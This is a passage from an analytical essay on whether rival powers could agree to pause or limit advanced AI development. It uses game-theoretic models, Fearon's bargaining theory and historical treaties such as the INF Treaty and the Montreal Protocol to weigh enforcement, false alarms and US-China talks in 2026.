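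A more precise red line would not necessarily solve the problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw difficulties. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A limit on chips is easy to monitor but may miss a better algorithm. A limit on self-improvement addresses the danger more directly, but governments may never agree on when a project has crossed it.

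Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could also use regular talks to clarify what they would tolerate, and a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

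They also dispute MIRI's timing, saying that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. Ambiguity probably deters some behaviour, but it works less well for holding a rival to a fixed pace, because a developer that does not know the limit cannot be sure of staying within it.

MIRI's solution is to draw the line much earlier, for instance at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Violations would be easier to observe, but drawing the line there would delay many of the benefits of AI.

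### The risk of escalation

Fear of retaliation may deter a strike. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Whether a strike is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a government thinks the race is. In Gan's example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60% if both countries race and 90% if both hold back. If a strike has an even chance of restoring mutual restraint, and both countries race otherwise, it raises the chance of survival to 75%, provided no war follows. A government that cares only about survival would therefore gain from striking only if the chance of a fatal war is below 20%. If mutual racing carried a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, that limit would fall to about 6%.

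Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they note that states have fought preventive wars before, and that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

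Better security could make the situation more dangerous. If companies learn to block covert sabotage and cyberattacks, which are the less escalatory options, only missiles remain. *Against racing to AGI* describes how a government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a powerful model there. For MAIM to stay stable, states would have to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable, which would also make their models easier to steal. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the further problem that it is unclear how an adversary would interpret an attack on data centres that serve both civilian and military users.

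Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that without agreed rules states would sabotage each other more chaotically. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, but it is weaker against someone who expects governments to overlook the danger or fail to act on it, because MAIM would then add a risk of war that would otherwise be small.

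Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later gave rough estimates for the main steps: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that sabotage, though too likely to ignore, isn't likely enough for an agreement to depend on it.

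### False alarms

So far, every punishment has followed a real breach. But inspectors may mistake a legitimate improvement for secret research, or a fault in the records for missing chips.

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem among firms in 1984. In their model, firms agree to limit output to keep prices high, but none can see how much the others produce. A low price might mean that a rival has cheated or only that demand is weak. As *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) explains, the firms respond to an unexpectedly low price with a temporary price war. These wars break out from time to time even if every firm has kept the agreement, but without them the firms would have no way to discourage cheating.

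The running payoffs show how costly false alarms can be. Suppose δ is 0.9, both developers use a grim trigger, and there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round. If V is the total value of restraint, then

V = 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10),

where 10 is the value of racing forever. This gives a V of about 20.3, or an average of about 2.0 a round instead of 2.5. After 14 rounds, the two developers are more likely than not to be racing, although neither has ever cheated.

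A much milder response may be enough. If detection is reliable, a single round of mutual racing lowers a cheater's payoff by 1.5 in the next round. That loss is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 today, more than the 0.7 gained by cheating. With the same rate of false alarms, restraint backed by this punishment is worth an average of 2.44 a round. The next table shows how the length of the punishment affects the value of restraint and the quality of monitoring required.

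| Length of mutual racing after an alarm | Average value of restraint per round | Chance of an alarm after a real breach needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.44 | 59% |
| 2 rounds | 2.38 | 35% |
| 5 rounds | 2.27 | 20% |
| Forever | 2.03 | 13% |

Harsh punishment substitutes for good monitoring, but the parties lose more when an alarm is false. Better inspection lets them threaten milder punishments. A short punishment is also easier to carry out, because calling it off gains each side only 1.5 instead of 15, so they are less tempted to renegotiate.

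Developers can forgive less when a breach might be decisive. Suppose a developer that races alone for one round has a 10% chance of securing a permanent lead. Even with reliable detection, one round of punishment no longer deters cheating, though two rounds do. Forgiveness also requires a long enough future. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares limited retaliation with the grim trigger when players sometimes act by mistake. It finds that a longer future gives players more reason to forgive, provided they can still punish the mistake properly.

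For an AI agreement, this favours responses that start small and are reversible. An unexplained gap in a data centre's records might lead to an immediate inspection. If the suspect could not explain the gap convincingly, the other side could resume only enough research to roughly match what the suspect might have gained, and stop again once the matter was settled. Destroying a data centre is neither small nor reversible. If the false alarm rate is 5% per round, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten rounds is about 40%, so a policy of striking at every alarm would probably be worse than having no agreement.

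### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

States can also respond too slowly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. Some years later, Russia began testing a new cruise missile.

| Date | Event |
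|---|---|
| About 2008 | Russia begins testing the missile |
| End of 2011 | American officials suspect a violation |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia in private |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia |
| Early 2017 | American officials say that Russia has deployed the missile |
| December 2017 | The United States restricts trade with two Russian companies and announces research on a missile of its own |
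| October 2018 | President Trump says that the United States will leave the treaty |
| February 2019 | Both countries suspend their obligations |
| August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect |

Russia denied the violation throughout and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. The United States had trouble proving its case in public without revealing how it had gathered the evidence. For several years it also had little to gain by leaving the treaty, because Russia could then deploy the missile openly while the United States had no equivalent ready. The trade restrictions and the threat of new American research were proportionate responses, but they came more than three years after the public accusation and did not change Russia's behaviour.

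When the United States finally left the treaty, it had reasons besides Russia's conduct. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned type, so some American officials wanted to be free of the limits anyway. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that a state will give up an agreement it still values to punish a cheater.

The delay did not decide the contest between the two countries, because a new cruise missile could not give Russia a lasting advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. An AI agreement might allow much less time to respond. The United States took about 17 months to go from suspecting a violation to raising it in private, while the response window in Gan's example is 12 months at the start of the pause.

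## Would rivals sign, and could outsiders undo the agreement?

The United States could accuse Russia of breaking the missile treaty because the two sides had agreed decades earlier on which missiles to ban. Rivals in AI have no such terms. They would first have to choose among many possible limits, most of which would suit one side better than the other. So two rivals can fail to sign an agreement even when both prefer one to a race.

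### Bargaining before enforcement

The political scientist James Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the repeated prisoner's dilemma covers only the enforcement of an agreement. States first have to bargain over which agreement to adopt. A long future makes enforcement easier because a cheater has more to lose, but it also makes bargaining harder because good terms are worth more if they will last for decades.

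In Fearon's model, two states choose between two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out for its favourite until one gives in, and then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma enforced by a grim trigger.

In the running payoffs, mutual restraint has so far left each side an even chance of gaining strategic control later. If the terms of the agreement can change those chances, each side still prefers the agreement to mutual racing as long as its own chance is at least 8%, so almost any division would leave both better off. But the side with worse terms has more to gain by cheating. At a δ of 0.32, the rivals can enforce only an even split. More patient rivals can also enforce uneven splits, so they have more possible terms to disagree about.

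The last column of the table applies Fearon's formula to a choice between two agreements, one splitting the chances 60–40 and the other 40–60. The better terms are worth 2.86 a year and the worse ones 2.14. Each year a side holds out, it gives up 1.14, the difference between the worse terms and racing.

| δ (one round = one year) | Chances of control that each side can have under an enforceable agreement | Average delay before one side gives in |
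|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 50% only | neither agreement is enforceable |
| 0.5 | 39% to 61% | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 27% to 73% | 11 months |
| 0.9 | 14% to 86% | 3 years |
| 0.95 | 11% to 89% | 6 years |

These delays are not inevitable, because the same game has equilibria in which one side gives in at once, and real negotiators can split the difference. Fearon notes that if each side can make any offer and knows the other's payoffs, the usual bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each can hold out to show that it can manage without one. AI is probably closer to this case, since governments can only guess how dangerous their rivals think a race would be.

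Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperating will end at a fixed time, because good terms are then worth less. A three-year pause might be easier to negotiate than a permanent settlement. AI developers also lose more than most negotiators by failing to settle, because the race goes on during the talks.

Fearon's main historical example is the arms race of the 1950s. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output." Fearon takes this as a reason for holding out. The race was costly, but Dulles expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. Poor monitoring was also an obstacle. Once satellites made it possible to count missiles, the two sides negotiated seriously, and then argued mostly about which missiles to count and how many each could have.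 The case is only suggestive. Matthew Evangelista, whom Fearon cites, concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could have got.

### A freeze or a chance to catch up

In AI, the hardest argument over terms would probably be between a leader and a follower. If both freeze their capabilities now, the leader stays ahead and the follower gives up its chance to overtake. If they wait until the follower has caught up, the leader loses an advantage it has invested in, and both will have less time to respond to cheating.

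If the leader would win 70% of open races, mutual racing is worth 1.48 to the leader and 0.52 to the follower. The leader would then reject any agreement that gave it less than a 22% chance of eventual control. The follower would do better to accept even an agreement that gave it no chance of control, because safety alone would be worth 0.7 to it, compared with 0.52 from racing.

But the follower would then gain 2.5 by cheating, and a grim trigger would deter it only if its δ were at least 0.93. The follower may therefore sign an agreement that it has a strong incentive to break. Fearon's model gives the same result for lopsided agreements in general, so a leader may get a worse agreement by using its full bargaining power than by offering fairer terms.

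Terms that let the follower catch up also let it demand more at the next negotiation, because racing is worth 1.0 to the follower once the two are level, instead of 0.52. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem, since the follower cannot promise not to use its new strength. The threat of retaliation does little to solve it, because the leader's retaliation is weaker once the follower has caught up. The leader could instead release chips or technology in small steps, each after a period of verified restraint, and stop if the follower raised its demands.

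Companies have similar conflicts. For example, a limit based on perplexity would most disadvantage the company that relied most on pretraining. A government can settle a dispute between companies by writing the terms itself, but no one can do that for two major powers.

### Agreements that ask for little

Rivals who cannot agree on demanding terms may settle for easy ones. Some scholars have concluded that enforcement matters less than game theorists suppose, because states comply with most of their treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance may be high because states avoid treaties that would be hard to enforce. They compare this to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing and avoids making more mistakes only by switching to easier music.

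A treaty's "depth" can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In one example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to enforce a 5% cut. Even the threat of a permanent trade war cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement.

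The historical evidence mostly fits the claim that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50% to 70%. When trade agreements became more demanding in the 1990s, members strengthened enforcement so that a country that lost a dispute could no longer veto the ruling. The missile treaty of 1987 and START in 1991 are exceptions, since both required real cuts without strong penalties. Downs and colleagues doubt these cuts were as deep as they look, because the collapse of Soviet power had changed what Moscow would have done without a treaty.

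Perfect compliance with an AI treaty might therefore be weak evidence that its members would keep to a pause. A better test is whether any member has given up something it wanted to build.

### More than two parties

The more members an agreement has, the harder it is to tell who has broken it. A company from one country might train a model in a second, using chips owned by a firm in a third. If a member's AI improves suddenly, the others may not know whether that member did forbidden research, stole another developer's work or learned from a published paper.

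False alarms also become more common with more members. If each member has a 2.5% chance of setting one off in any round, two members will produce at least one in about 5% of rounds, and ten members in about 22%. Under a grim trigger, a ten-member agreement would last four or five rounds on average, even if nobody cheated.

Trade sanctions can target a single cheater more easily than a return to racing can, but each member would prefer that the others bear the cost. Coalitions that impose sanctions often weaken for this reason, as companies and governments quietly keep trading with the target.

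Having more states in a negotiation has one advantage, which is that a state holding out for better terms risks being left behind if the rest sign without it. Fearon gives an example from European negotiations in the 1980s, when France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area if Britain kept delaying. This pressure could work on a middle-sized country with a few AI companies, but not on the United States or China, because an agreement without either would achieve very little.

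### What outsiders can take

A state that stays out of an agreement can race while the members hold back. If it has enough chips and talent to reach the frontier, it becomes a lone racer, and each member gets S instead of C.

Suppose this has a 20% chance of happening in any round. Restraint is then worth 2.12 a round to each member instead of 2.5. If a member that cheated would still beat the outsider, and mutual racing would be worth the same, the grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49. At a 50% chance, it rises to 0.75. An outsider can therefore undo an agreement before winning anything, because members that expect to lose the prize to it have less reason to keep the agreement.

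Restraint can increase the danger if a rival doesn't join in. Gan simulated two domestic rules for a leading country whose rival kept racing. One capped the monthly risk of catastrophe, and the other made developers wait before using new models in research. Both lowered the risk from the leader's own AI but raised the risk for the world, because they slowed the leader late in the race, when systems were very capable and the rival could catch up.

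Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. A member can punish the company that publishes such a model but cannot recall the copies. If the model exceeds the members' agreed limit, every state and company with enough chips can build on it, including those that would never have reached that level alone. An agreement would therefore need a rule about publication as well as development, and each government would have to enforce it at home. A pause does help the members in one way, because outsiders that depend on copying the leaders soon have less to copy.

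### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of a treaty that dealt with outsiders successfully. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country has now joined. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), attributes much of this success to the treaty's trade measures. Members agreed not to trade the restricted chemicals, or products that contained them, such as refrigerators, with countries that stayed out. The treaty took effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A fund later helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

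Trade measures work better as membership grows. Suppose a country gains 0.7 by staying out of a treaty, and would lose 2.0 if it could not trade the relevant goods with anyone. If members account for 20% of that trade, the country loses only 0.4 by staying out, so it does not join. Once they account for more than 35%, it does better to join, and its joining increases the loss for those still outside. A minimum level of membership helps the first countries past this point, because the treaty binds none of them until enough others have signed.

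The members must also be willing to carry out the threat, even though they would lose trade too. Barrett argues that they were willing because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have taken the business and kept damaging the ozone layer.

Downs and colleagues are less impressed by the protocol. They cite a 1994 paper by Barrett suggesting that it may have added little to what countries would have done alone, and note that most of the early cuts came before ratification. This criticism applies best to the original treaty, which required a 50% cut in the main chemicals, while later amendments required countries to phase them out. The protocol is still better evidence that trade measures can get countries to join a treaty than that they can get countries to give up something very valuable.

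Advanced chips are the obvious equivalent for AI. Only a few companies make them, or the machines that produce them, so members could refuse to supply any country that stayed out. But AI differs from the ozone case in several ways:

- Industry found affordable substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals. A state that wants the military advantages of the most capable AI has no obvious substitute for it.
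- One small country that kept making the chemicals did limited damage. One outsider with very capable AI could win the prize or cause the catastrophe.
- Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border, but not a model that people download.
- A chip embargo loses its force once the outsider can make good enough chips itself, and the embargo gives it a reason to learn how.

### The United States and China in late 2026

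Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

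Much of this is still vague. Two days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

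Bessent said afterwards that the presidents did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. It could still prevent an accidental war, but it is shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues because keeping it would not require either country to slow its AI development.

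Under Fearon's theory, states that think a serious agreement would be unenforceable may hold talks like these either to sign a vague agreement for political reasons or to discuss how to make enforcement possible. Exchanging testing methods could be a first step towards verification, but neither government has publicly proposed limiting the pace of development in a way that inspectors could check.

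The official positions are hard to take at face value. A rival that is behind has reason to call for restraint whether or not it would restrain itself, because restraint would also slow the leader. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. They also quote Trump's view of the contest: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

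Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models are rough. The AI Futures Project's figure of four to eight months is a judgement, and Gan's figure of six months is an assumption based on it. The gap in chips may be much larger. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. If American officials expect China's shortage of chips to widen their lead, and Chinese officials expect to overcome the shortage, each side will expect its position to improve and so have a reason to hold out, as Dulles did.

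Among experts, Martin and Kelly are more hopeful about the prospects than Wagman. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was a much easier subject than AI or chip controls, and that starting with easier subjects could build trust. A pause looks unlikely soon because Trump opposes global rules, but the two governments now have regular talks in which they could discuss one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

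### Pressure with and without a way out

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new rule requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

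Pressure of this kind can make a rival more willing to negotiate. In a version of Fearon's model where neither state knows how much the other would lose without a deal, the state that would lose more gives in sooner. With a discount rate of 10% a year, a state that loses 1.2 times the value in dispute each year holds out for 11 years, while one that loses 1.8 times that value holds out for 14 months.

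But pressure gives a rival a reason to sign only if the agreement would end that pressure. Suppose that chip controls cut the follower's chance of winning an open race from 50% to 30%. The table compares what happens if the leader lifts the controls in return for restraint with what happens if the controls remain and the follower's chance is still 30% under the agreement. The payoff from secret racing stays at 3.2.

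| | Follower's payoff from mutual racing | Follower's payoff from the agreement | Gain from agreeing | δ needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Controls end with the agreement | 0.52 | 2.50 | 1.98 | 0.26 |
| Controls stay whatever happens | 0.52 | 1.78 | 1.26 | 0.53 |

If the agreement ends the controls, the follower is keener to sign and more likely to comply. Permanent controls have the opposite effect. If the follower also believes that the leader will add new controls whatever the follower does, it may decide that no agreement is possible and put all its effort into making its own chips.

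The controls also reduce what the leader gains from an even agreement. With a 70% chance of winning a race, the leader gains only 1.02, down from 1.5, and needs a δ of at least 0.41 to keep the agreement. More effective controls may therefore make the leader less willing to accept the deal they were supposed to produce.

American policy so far looks more like permanent pressure. AsiaOne reports that Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, not as something to trade for Chinese restraint. China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, while it tries to build its own supply. If it succeeds, an offer to lift chip export controls will be worth less to China.

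The United States could make the offer more credible by stating what China would have to do, and what inspectors would have to confirm, before it relaxed the controls. It would also need to be able to keep that promise. A president can order the Commerce Department to withdraw a rule, but in early December Congress was considering writing stricter chip controls into its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Unless such a law let the president waive the controls, China would have to trust Congress to repeal them.
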